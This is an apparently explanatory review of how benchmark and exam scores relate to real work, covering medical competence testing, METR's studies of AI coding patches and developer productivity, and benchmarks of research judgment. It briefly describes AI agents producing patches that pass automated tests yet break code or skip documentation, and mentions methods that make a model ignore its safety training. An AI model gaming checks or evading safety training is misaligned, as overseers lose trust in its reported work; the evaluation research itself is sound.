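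Participants worked alone on five tasks: using a pipette accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. They received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, from growing cells to producing the virus.

Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

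In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest disadvantage to a large benefit. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

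The results only partly fit a division between facts that AI could supply and manual skills that it could not. The researchers expected novices to struggle with growing cells because people usually learn sterile technique, and how to recognise healthy cells, from a mentor. But more than half of the participants managed it even without AI, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, although people can write this knowledge down.

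The trial can't show how much current models would help. Most of its models dated from mid-2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived only in the trial's last weeks, and developers have released much stronger models since. The trial also measured what novices could do with AI, not what AI or an expert could do. A trained biologist might have gained more from the same models, because they would have recognised a wrong sequence and known what to ask next. They might also have gained less, because they already knew how to keep cells alive.

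## Passing a test and doing the job

Doctors take exams before they can treat patients alone, so medical educators have long had to ask how much they can learn from an exam result about a doctor's later work. In 1990 George Miller argued that medical schools relied too heavily on testing students' knowledge and paid too little attention to how they would behave in a real consultation. He divided clinical competence into four levels, which educators call Miller's pyramid.

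A student who "knows" can pick out the symptoms of a heart attack in a multiple-choice exam. A student who "knows how" can read a case and work out what to do. To "show how", the student has to examine someone, often an actor playing a patient, while an assessor watches. The top level of Miller's pyramid, "does", is how a doctor acts when "functioning independently in a clinical practice", in Miller's words as quoted in *The ASK-SEAT*. *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education* (Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith, 2019) describes the model as the basis for an important move from theoretical exams toward exams of clinical performance.

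Researchers often don't measure the top level. *Exploring the activities and outcomes of digital teaching and learning*, a review of digital training in practical skills for health and social care, found 24 studies that measured knowledge or its application, 42 that measured performance under test conditions, and none that measured what students later did independently with patients.

AI benchmarks have moved up the same levels. Exam-style questions test what a model knows, and XpertBench's written analyses mostly test whether it knows how to apply that knowledge. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index require finished work under test conditions, so they belong at the "shows how" level. A model reaches the "does" level only when it does work for people who will use the result.

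### What exams predict about people

In a study that Jan-Joost Rethans and colleagues reported in 1991, actors trained to play patients visited Dutch general practitioners in their own practices, and the doctors did not know which patients were actors. The same doctors also saw such patients in an exam. They did more of what the standards for each complaint required in the exam, and their exam scores were a poor guide to their scores in ordinary practice. They may have done less in practice out of carelessness, but a doctor with a full waiting room also has to leave something out, and choosing what to leave out is part of the job.

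Performance also varies from one case to the next. In the 1970s Arthur Elstein and colleagues found that a doctor's skill on one diagnostic problem poorly predicted the same doctor's skill on another, because so much depends on knowing the particular disease. Medical examiners responded by using many short cases instead of a few long ones. If models are equally uneven, the five public GDPval tasks for each occupation are far too few to show how good a model is at a single occupation such as nursing, although the whole public set may give a reasonable average across occupations.

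Employers have a similar problem when they test applicants. In a 2022 reanalysis, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that later job performance has a correlation of .40 with scores on job knowledge tests and .33 with scores on work samples, in which applicants carry out part of the actual job. Squaring these correlations shows that the tests account for about 16% and 11% of the variation in performance. An influential 1998 review had given higher estimates, .48 and .54. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had often overcorrected for employers seeing the performance only of people they hire.

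Work samples and knowledge tests both still predict job performance much better than prior experience, which has a correlation of .06 with performance. But work samples predict it no better than knowledge tests do, even though they resemble the job more closely. Making a benchmark's tasks more like real work may not improve its predictions much either.

### Why a pass means less for a model

An exam covers a small part of a job, and examiners infer that people who pass can do the rest. They can do this because people tend to acquire the tested and untested abilities together. A law graduate who can analyse a contract under exam conditions has usually spent years reading other people's contracts, meeting deadlines and having tutors point out mistakes. The bar exam also leaves out abilities that nearly every candidate has, such as remembering what a client said yesterday or noticing that the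 client is upset.

A model acquires its abilities differently from people, so it may lack the ones an exam doesn't test. It might resemble a programmer who consistently writes correct code but never thinks to document it. A software company would soon notice such a programmer and probably find the combination strange.

The correlations that Sackett and colleagues estimated therefore don't transfer to models. Researchers would have to estimate them again by scoring many models on a test and then on the job. Test scores might turn out to predict job performance for models too, since models that do well on one benchmark often do well on others. But until researchers check, passing an exam is weaker evidence of job performance for a model than for a person.

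### Code that passed its tests

Programming is a good place to look for such a gap because software projects already have two standards for code. Automated tests run the code and check its output. Maintainers review each proposed change, or patch, and decide whether to merge it into the shared code.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do, compared the two standards on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per task, averaging 1.3 hours. One task was to write a function that cuts out part of a text while treating each emoji as one character, even a family emoji that the computer stores as several characters. The original developer had written 26 tests for it, covering cases such as an empty text and a starting point beyond the end.

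METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the tests on 38% of attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points. The researchers then examined 15 of the agent's patches by hand, including four that had passed, and found that none was ready to merge.

| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
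| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or inadequate | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Faults outside the core function, which the tests were meant to check, were about as common in patches that passed as in those that failed. For example, passing was a poor guide to whether the agent had also written documentation. This is weak evidence, since only four patches passed, and the researchers had no comparable figures for human programmers. But it is consistent with the suspicion that a model's tested and untested abilities may not be correlated.

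An unmergeable patch can still be useful. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix one of these patches, or 26 minutes if the patch had passed the tests. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours on average, so starting from a passing patch might save a lot of time. The estimates are rough, though, and the people who made them had not written the original code.

#### Maintainers as judges

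The reviewers in that study were METR's own staff, and they looked at one model. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The patches addressed 95 of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

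The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%.

Even after the adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rates averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated scores. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed. Without the adjustment, the difference was about 35 points.

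Maintainers rejected some patches because of poor style or failure to follow the project's conventions. They rejected others because the patch broke other code or did not solve the problem, so the tests had missed ordinary bugs as well as matters of style. Code quality also differed between models that passed similar numbers of tests, which someone choosing between them by test score would have missed. The maintainers reviewed 61 passing patches from GPT-5, 60 from Claude Opus 4 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the other two.

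The comparison favoured the models in some ways, because the maintainers ignored the usual requirement that a patch include its own tests. But the models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and tries again. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human patches, which would have made the human work look better.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but valid solution. This was uncommon in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed patches for 27 issues that had failed the tests and found valid work on only one issue.

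### Developers with and without AI

Neither study measured whether AI saves anyone time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial at METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on their own open-source projects. They had worked on these projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

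The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected to take 24% less time, and afterwards they still believed they had taken 20% less. Outside experts were also wrong, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and reading the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted.

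The sample was small. The plausible range for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to less experienced developers or unfamiliar projects. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reported a trial with 96 Google engineers in which AI reduced the time spent on a set task by about 21%. An earlier experiment, in which developers built a very simple web server and could see the tests in advance, found a reduction of 56%. AI helped most where the researchers had defined the work completely, but the studies also used different tools and people, so the kind of task can't account for the whole difference.

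#### The follow-up

The 2025 slowdown appears to be out of date. METR (2026) began a new trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. The plausible ranges were wide, from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

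METR considers these figures unreliable because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand.

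Suppose AI cuts the time for half of a developer's tasks by 80% and makes no difference to the other half. If the developer submits only tasks from the second half, the trial will show no effect. METR therefore thinks the estimates probably understate the benefit.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI reduced task times by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected a large benefit, and by 25% for the developer who appeared to gain most. The 25% estimate is probably too high, since the best of 57 noisy results will usually include some luck. None of the three estimates can account for tasks that developers never submitted.

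#### What has changed since

Developers have also changed how they use AI. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* attributes much of the practical improvement between April and December 2025 to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex rather than to better models. These tools let a model work through a programming job by itself. In the first trial, developers mostly worked alongside the AI in an editor. By the second, some were running several agents at once and working on something else while they waited, which made it hard to record how long a task took.

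Evidence from AI companies suggests much larger effects in 2026, although none of it comes from a randomised trial. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. The maintainers' reviews are a reason to check that assumption.

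METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. It found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Outsiders cannot fully check this figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers.

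OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closer to measuring performance on the job, because it covers tasks that the company's researchers actually gave to agents. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the figures are least informative about the most ambiguous work.

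Agents' performance still varies widely between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November agents completed 46% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

### Standards, context or old models

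The simplest explanation for why work that passes the tests can still be unacceptable is that nobody told the models about every standard they had to meet. Documentation and tidy code don't raise test scores, and developers who train models to pass automated tests may encourage them to neglect both. METR thinks better prompts and tools could fix many of the remaining problems with code quality. If so, the models may already have been capable of acceptable work but weren't asked for it in the right way.

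This does not explain the patches that broke other code or failed to solve the problem. Maintainers want working code regardless of their style preferences, and that requirement doesn't have to be spelled out in a model's instructions.

Missing context explains the slowdown in the 2025 trial better than it explains the test results. Developers told Becker and colleagues that the AI did not use important unstated knowledge about their projects, and AI slowed them down more on work they knew well. For instance, a developer may remember that an obvious solution the team tried two years ago caused trouble for one group of users. But for the 18 tasks in the earlier study, METR had checked that the descriptions were clear and required no private information, and the projects' discussions were public. The agent had access to what it needed but still failed to produce a mergeable patch.

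Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was used in both METR reviews and the trial, is far weaker than the models available in late 2026. The apparent change from slowdown to speedup suggests that better AI tools removed at least some of the difficulty. The faults that maintainers found also changed. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate barely rose, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality.

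A fairly small experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could give a current model the same issues, first with the original request, then with the project's written standards, and finally with one round of comments from a maintainer. If the written standards removed most of the rejections, the main problem was an incomplete request. If the comments helped instead, the model was probably missing knowledge that maintainers use to recognise a bad patch but had not written down. Patches that still failed after both would be better evidence that the model lacked an ability.

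A company could use the model well in either of the first two cases, as long as commenting on a patch took less time than writing it. So a low acceptance rate on a first attempt doesn't show that AI cannot automate programming.

### Whether the gap is closing

In METR's reviews, the gap between automated scores and acceptance by maintainers may have widened over time. Across the five models, acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than automated scores, but the result was not statistically significant at the 5% level. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap appeared to be narrowing. The data are too noisy to show whether the gap is widening or narrowing overall, and the newest model they cover is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

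The gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance can widen even as results improve for an employer. Suppose a model's test score rises from 40% to 80% while the share of its patches that maintainers accept rises from 10% to 40%. The gap grows from 30 points to 40, but the chance that a passing patch is acceptable doubles, from one in four to one in two. Once test scores approach 100%, any further rise in acceptance must narrow the gap.

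Acceptable work has become more common in at least one setting, the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index. But further progress may be hard to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

The standard for acceptable work may change as well. METR warns that maintainers could judge code differently as agents write and review more of it. Projects require documentation partly because the next person to work on the code has little time to read it. If the next reader is usually an AI that reads quickly, maintainers might stop requiring some of that documentation, and more patches would be acceptable without being any better. Maintainers might equally become stricter if agents sent them more plausible patches than they had time to review.

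## Research judgment

Research judgment is skill in choosing questions, designing studies and deciding what results mean. Researchers often call it research taste. *Research Taste*, by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson, defines the term as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry.

Suppose a hospital laboratory wants to know why some patients' wounds heal slowly. Its researchers first have to choose a question, such as whether bacteria or poor blood supply matters more. They then have to design a study that could tell the two apart, so they can't recruit only patients with infected wounds. If wounds on one ward heal unusually fast, they have to notice and decide whether the cause is the ward's dressings, its younger patients or luck. They also have to know when to stop, either because the answer is clear enough or because this study will never provide one.

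Research judgment is different from technical skill. A technician can measure bacteria flawlessly even if nobody needs the measurement, and a model that proves a famous conjecture is working on a problem that mathematicians chose. Judgment also differs from novelty, since a new idea may be bad and a familiar method may be the best choice. *TasteVal*, the benchmark for designing machine-learning experiments, used a model to check how original the final submissions were. The model found no newly invented component in the 540 AI submissions it labelled or in any of the human experts' submissions. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined published components, and another 20% followed an existing recipe.

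### Surprising results

In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar studied how scientists reason by watching them work. In *How scientists think*, he describes this as a way to investigate creative thinking in a real-world setting. He recorded laboratory meetings, interviewed the scientists, and read their grant proposals, notebooks and drafts. Unlike the researchers who interviewed fire commanders, he did not have to rely on people's memories of their thinking.

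Foresight Institute's *Learning from science*, quoting a magazine article on the research, reports that more than 50% of the scientists' data was unexpected, and more than 75% in some laboratories, although they mostly used established techniques. Times Higher Education also reports unexpected results from more than half of the experiments discussed in six years of recordings. People probably bring puzzles to meetings more often than routine successes, so the share among all experiments may be lower.

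The scientists often discarded data that made no sense. This is frequently the right decision, because a strange result is more likely to come from a contaminated sample than from a discovery, but the exceptions are hard to recognise. *Kevin Dunbar*, a summary of his 2010 talk, describes how members of four molecular biology laboratories explained an unexpected finding by comparing it with a similar one. Laboratories that were not making progress tended to stick to close comparisons, such as explaining one result in *E. coli* bacteria with another. Four laboratories are too few to show that wider comparisons lead to success, and some groups may have had harder problems.

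According to *How real science labs work* (2014), Dunbar advised laboratories to give people overlapping projects so that they would discuss one another's work, and to use surprising results to generate new hypotheses. A benchmark with a fixed goal can discourage following up on surprises. If a model has to predict which wounds will become infected, any time it spends investigating why one ward's wounds heal fast is likely to lower its score, even if that ward's dressings turn out to be the most important finding.

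### How well experts agree

Benchmark designers can score research judgment against experts' opinions only if the experts agree reasonably well. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice tested how well its own reviewers agree. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the 2014 experiment, in which the organisers randomly divided the reviewers into two committees and sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to both. Each paper normally had at least three reviewers.

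*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that two committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers in the final comparison, or 25.9%. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would disagree on 37.5% (2 × ¼ × ¾), so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and found about as much inconsistency as before. The committees had particular trouble agreeing on the best work. One chose 29 papers for talks and the other 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Random choices would have produced about one shared paper (29 × 25 ÷ 882 ≈ 0.8).

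Those reviewers could at least read finished papers with results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement did not improve across all the revised preferences, but it rose to 68% among those held with strong confidence.

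The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of them, narrowly above chance. Part of the gap came from the wording of the test. Each proposal answered a question, and models gave too much weight to how well it did so, despite instructions not to. On 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question, models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when the team removed the question.

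Baig and colleagues also recorded why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In another 23%, they had different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalise. Researchers could settle some of those disagreements by running the experiments.

### Ideas before and after the experiments

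An earlier Stanford study found that expert reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than human experts' ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the model's ideas also led to better research. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 24. All the ideas were in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language.

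The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote short papers about them. They could change details, such as which dataset to use, but not the core method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from. The average scores, out of 10, were:

| | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
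|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

After the experiments, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas finished ahead, but with only 43 projects, this lead could be due to chance. So the study shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but not that the human ideas were better. An idea's score on paper poorly predicted its score after the experiments. The AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting even tended to score lower on excitement afterwards.

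The ban on changing the method made the comparison fair but removed much of the judgment from the work. A researcher who saw an idea failing after 20 hours would normally change or abandon it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also very old by the standards of late 2026, so current models' ideas may hold up better.

### Predicting which idea will work

A researcher who could predict which ideas would fail could avoid wasting 100 hours on them. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of prediction in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using pairs of methods from conference papers. One pair consisted of two ways to make a model ignore its safety training. The task was to predict which method had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

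The team trained GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 older pairs and gave it access to earlier papers. The model then chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. On a harder set of 45 NLP pairs, it scored 64.4%, while groups of five experts deciding by majority vote scored 48.9%. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, and most had published on the topic they were judging.

The experts did surprisingly poorly, but the difference was only seven correct answers, 29 against 22. Their 48.9% also can't be compared with the 77%, which comes from easier pairs. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which Wen and colleagues call no better than guessing. But a model had to answer correctly with the two ideas in both orders, so guessing each time would have scored 25%.

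Published papers also omit most failed ideas. Wen and colleagues partly addressed this by testing the system on 35 unpublished ideas that participants in the Stanford study had carried out. The system chose correctly 63.6% of the time, which is useful but well below 77%.

By the autumn of 2026, models could make such predictions without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models how much each of 269 ideas would change a program's score on a machine-learning task. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49).

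Under a simple statistical model, a predictor's top-ranked idea has, on average, √R² times the best idea's advantage over an average idea. Opus 5.5's R² is 0.49, so that fraction is 0.7. If the best of many ideas would raise accuracy by ten points more than an average idea, Opus 5.5's first choice would raise it by about seven points more than an average idea. That would be very useful to a laboratory that can test only one idea in 50.

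The study probably makes real research look easier to predict than it is. The ideas came from models that the researchers had asked to improve the score half the time and worsen it the other half, and such a mixture is easier to sort than a list of sincere attempts at improvement. All the models also underestimated large effects, which are often the most valuable to find. The study has no human comparison, so it does not show whether experts would have done better.

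Results in the natural sciences appear to be harder to predict. On *SciPredict*, models predicted 14 to 26% of experimental results correctly, and experts about 20%. But the experts were much better at judging which of their predictions to trust. They were right on 80% of the questions they considered most predictable and 5% of those they considered least predictable, whereas the models' estimates of predictability were unreliable. An expert who knows that a prediction is little better than a guess can run the experiment instead.

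### What other researchers choose

Predicting results helps researchers choose among methods for an agreed goal. It helps less with deciding which goals are worth pursuing, so some tests use the research community's choices as a standard.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to predict which of two papers would receive more citations. They used 720,341 pairs, each from the same field and period, and showed the models only titles and abstracts. Training raised the accuracy of the medium-sized Qwen3-30B from 69.7% to 82.7%. It did equally well on papers from 2025, newer than any in its training data. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, so a general-purpose model had already learned most of what the test measures.

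Tong and colleagues then used their trained judge to teach another model to propose follow-up research. Other models rated its ideas as having more potential after this training, but given the Stanford results, ratings of ideas that nobody has carried out are weak evidence. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality because, as Trehan and Chopra (2026) point out in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, they depend heavily on how visible the authors and their laboratory are. A model could also do well by recognising fashionable topics.

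Trehan and Chopra tested models' research taste by checking whether they agreed with authors' own suggestions for future work. They gave eight models a summary of a project and two possible next steps, one from the project's authors and one from a similar paper. Each model saw 80 such pairs in both orders. The models chose the authors' suggestion both times on 45 to 67.5% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. Ten people who tried some of the questions chose it 61% of the time, but they saw each pair in only one order, so guessing would have given them 50%. A program that always chose the step most similar to the project summary would have scored 80%, more than any of the models, so agreement with authors is a doubtful measure of taste.

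In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared models with whole research communities. They gave six models the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They measured how closely the proposals resembled the papers that researchers published in 2026, using the resemblance among those papers as the human level. The proposals' resemblance to the papers was about 26% of the human level for cited literature and 18% for ideas. The proposals often addressed the same problems as the papers but seldom proposed the same methods.

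The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because a published method has usually been revised after experiments, while the models wrote their proposals before running anything. The models also included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which are much weaker than the best available. When Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and papers without knowing which were which, the proposals that resembled no human paper received the lowest ratings. This suggests that the models did not differ from researchers by finding good ideas that the researchers had missed, though reviewers may undervalue unfamiliar ideas.

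### Designing and choosing experiments

*TasteVal* comes closer to a researcher's daily work. A model or a human expert describes an experiment, a separate AI agent writes the code and runs it, and the model or expert uses the result to decide what to try next. Each attempt has 40 hours of computing time on a single chip. The main measure is a multiplier that shows how efficiently a model uses that time compared with an expert. If an expert needs 20 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 10, the model's multiplier is 2.

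Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3 relative to the best human attempt on each task, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. These results are strong evidence that models can design experiments and learn from the results, at least when they get a reliable score quickly. When the team hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts never tried the tasks with the scoring method hidden.

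The models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts the team reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. If identical runs differ by 0.5 points, a gain of 0.3 points is probably luck. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. It also rarely abandoned an idea partway through, because it bundled several training runs into one experiment. Better instructions might correct both habits, since repeating a run is easy when asked.

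The benchmark supplies the research problem, so it does not test whether a model can choose one. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) left more of the choice to the models. Six models, working alone and in teams, read seven new NLP papers and proposed five small experiments in response to each. They also forecast whether each experiment would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five from most to least worthwhile. Other AI agents then tried to run all 415 experiments and completed 412.

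A panel of models judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The forecasts were fairly good. Their Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities, where 0 is perfect) was 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the success rate on the other papers.

The models were less impressive at ranking experiments. The experiment that a model ranked first was the panel's favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random choice, but the experiment that the model had written down first was the favourite about as often. The models could evidently produce good experiments, but Kanke found no evidence that ranking them helped. No people took part, so human researchers might also do no better by ranking their ideas than by choosing their first one. The panel's preferences may differ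 from those of experts, particularly because two of its three members were among the models being studied.

### Experience or prediction

Many researchers regard research judgment as a distinct ability that people develop slowly through feedback on their own projects. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, argues that it requires both theoretical knowledge and hands-on familiarity with research. He suggests that people without this familiarity help with someone else's project. On this view, reading papers is not enough, because they seldom describe abandoned questions, failed attempts or the reasons for stopping. For example, a Moscow physicist who spent days adjusting a sapphire crystal's suspension before accepting a measurement had learned something that was missing from his group's articles.

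However, by Kahneman and Klein's standards, a researcher's own projects are a poor way to learn judgment. Someone who completes two projects a year has seen the results of only 20 projects after a decade, and rarely learns how the rejected alternatives would have turned out. The experts' low scores in Wen and colleagues' study and the disagreements at NeurIPS are consistent with this.

Others treat research judgment as a kind of prediction that models can learn from the published record. Wen and colleagues' system learned from 6,000 comparisons, more than any researcher could make personally. The main problem is that an accurate prediction does not show that an experiment is worth running. If a researcher is already 95% sure of a yes-or-no result, the experiment provides only about 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit when both results are equally likely. Even a very uncertain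 result may be one that nobody needs to know. Kanke's findings fit this distinction, since the models forecast reasonably well but their rankings added nothing measurable.

Defenders of the prediction view could reply that importance is also predictable, for example from how much later work depended on similar findings. The published record contains some of that information, but very little about questions that researchers considered and never pursued.

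The two views also overlap. An AI company can record thousands of its models' experiments, including the failures, and train new models on them. Research judgment might then depend on feedback from projects, as the experience view holds, without taking years to acquire. On *TasteVal*, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although nobody outside the companies knows how much of the increase comes from such training.

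One way to separate the views would be to train two copies of the same model, one only on published papers and the other also on complete records of research projects, including abandoned ones. Both would receive the same budget to choose experiments in a field new to them, alongside human researchers who had read equally widely but completed different numbers of projects. If the model trained only on papers chose as well as the other, and the experienced researchers did no better than the novices, the prediction view would gain a lot of support. If practical experience helped both the models and the people, the published record would be missing something important.

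To score the choices fairly, the organisers would also have to run the experiments that everyone rejected. Kanke could do this because each experiment took less than an hour. For a five-year research programme, the organisers could probably follow only a few of the alternatives.

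## The argument from benchmark scores to automated research

Researchers at leading AI companies already hand a lot of their daily work to AI. As Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report, some observers take this as evidence that fully automated AI research is on the way. Benchmark scores are the other main evidence, but they support that conclusion only if several premises are true:

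1. Research benchmarks sample the work that researchers do.
2. AI models match or beat experts on these benchmarks.
3. The work that the benchmarks leave out is either similar to the work they include or too minor to matter.
4. An AI that can do all the parts can do the whole, because nothing is lost in combining them.
5. Therefore, AI can automate research.

"Automate" can mean that a laboratory could dismiss its researchers and carry on as before, or that it could keep them and work several times faster. The first claim depends on all four premises. The second could be true even if models do poorly at the work the benchmarks leave out, as long as that work takes up little of the researchers' time.

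### What research benchmarks sample

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, has seven tasks in machine-learning engineering. In one, the solver rewrites code to run faster on a chip. In another, they repair a deliberately damaged language model. In most of the tasks, solvers can check their score as they work. METR compared AI agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The agents were quick to try things, and given two hours in total, the best of them scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts made better use of extra time. They were narrowly ahead at eight hours, and scored about twice as high as the best agents at 32 hours, spread over several attempts.

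PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests a longer stretch of research. An agent receives one of 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference and has to reproduce its main results without seeing the original code. The paper still supplies the question, the method and the expected result. The papers' authors helped write the rubrics, which contain 8,316 separate requirements. The best agent at the time scored 21%.

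In December 2025 OpenAI still used PaperBench to test whether GPT-5.2 could help improve AI systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a newer set of five tests. One contains 41 real bugs that arose in OpenAI's own experiments and took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of 41. In another, the model tries to train a small language model as fast as possible on a single chip. The score is the share of the original training time that it saves. The best human solution saves 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.2762).

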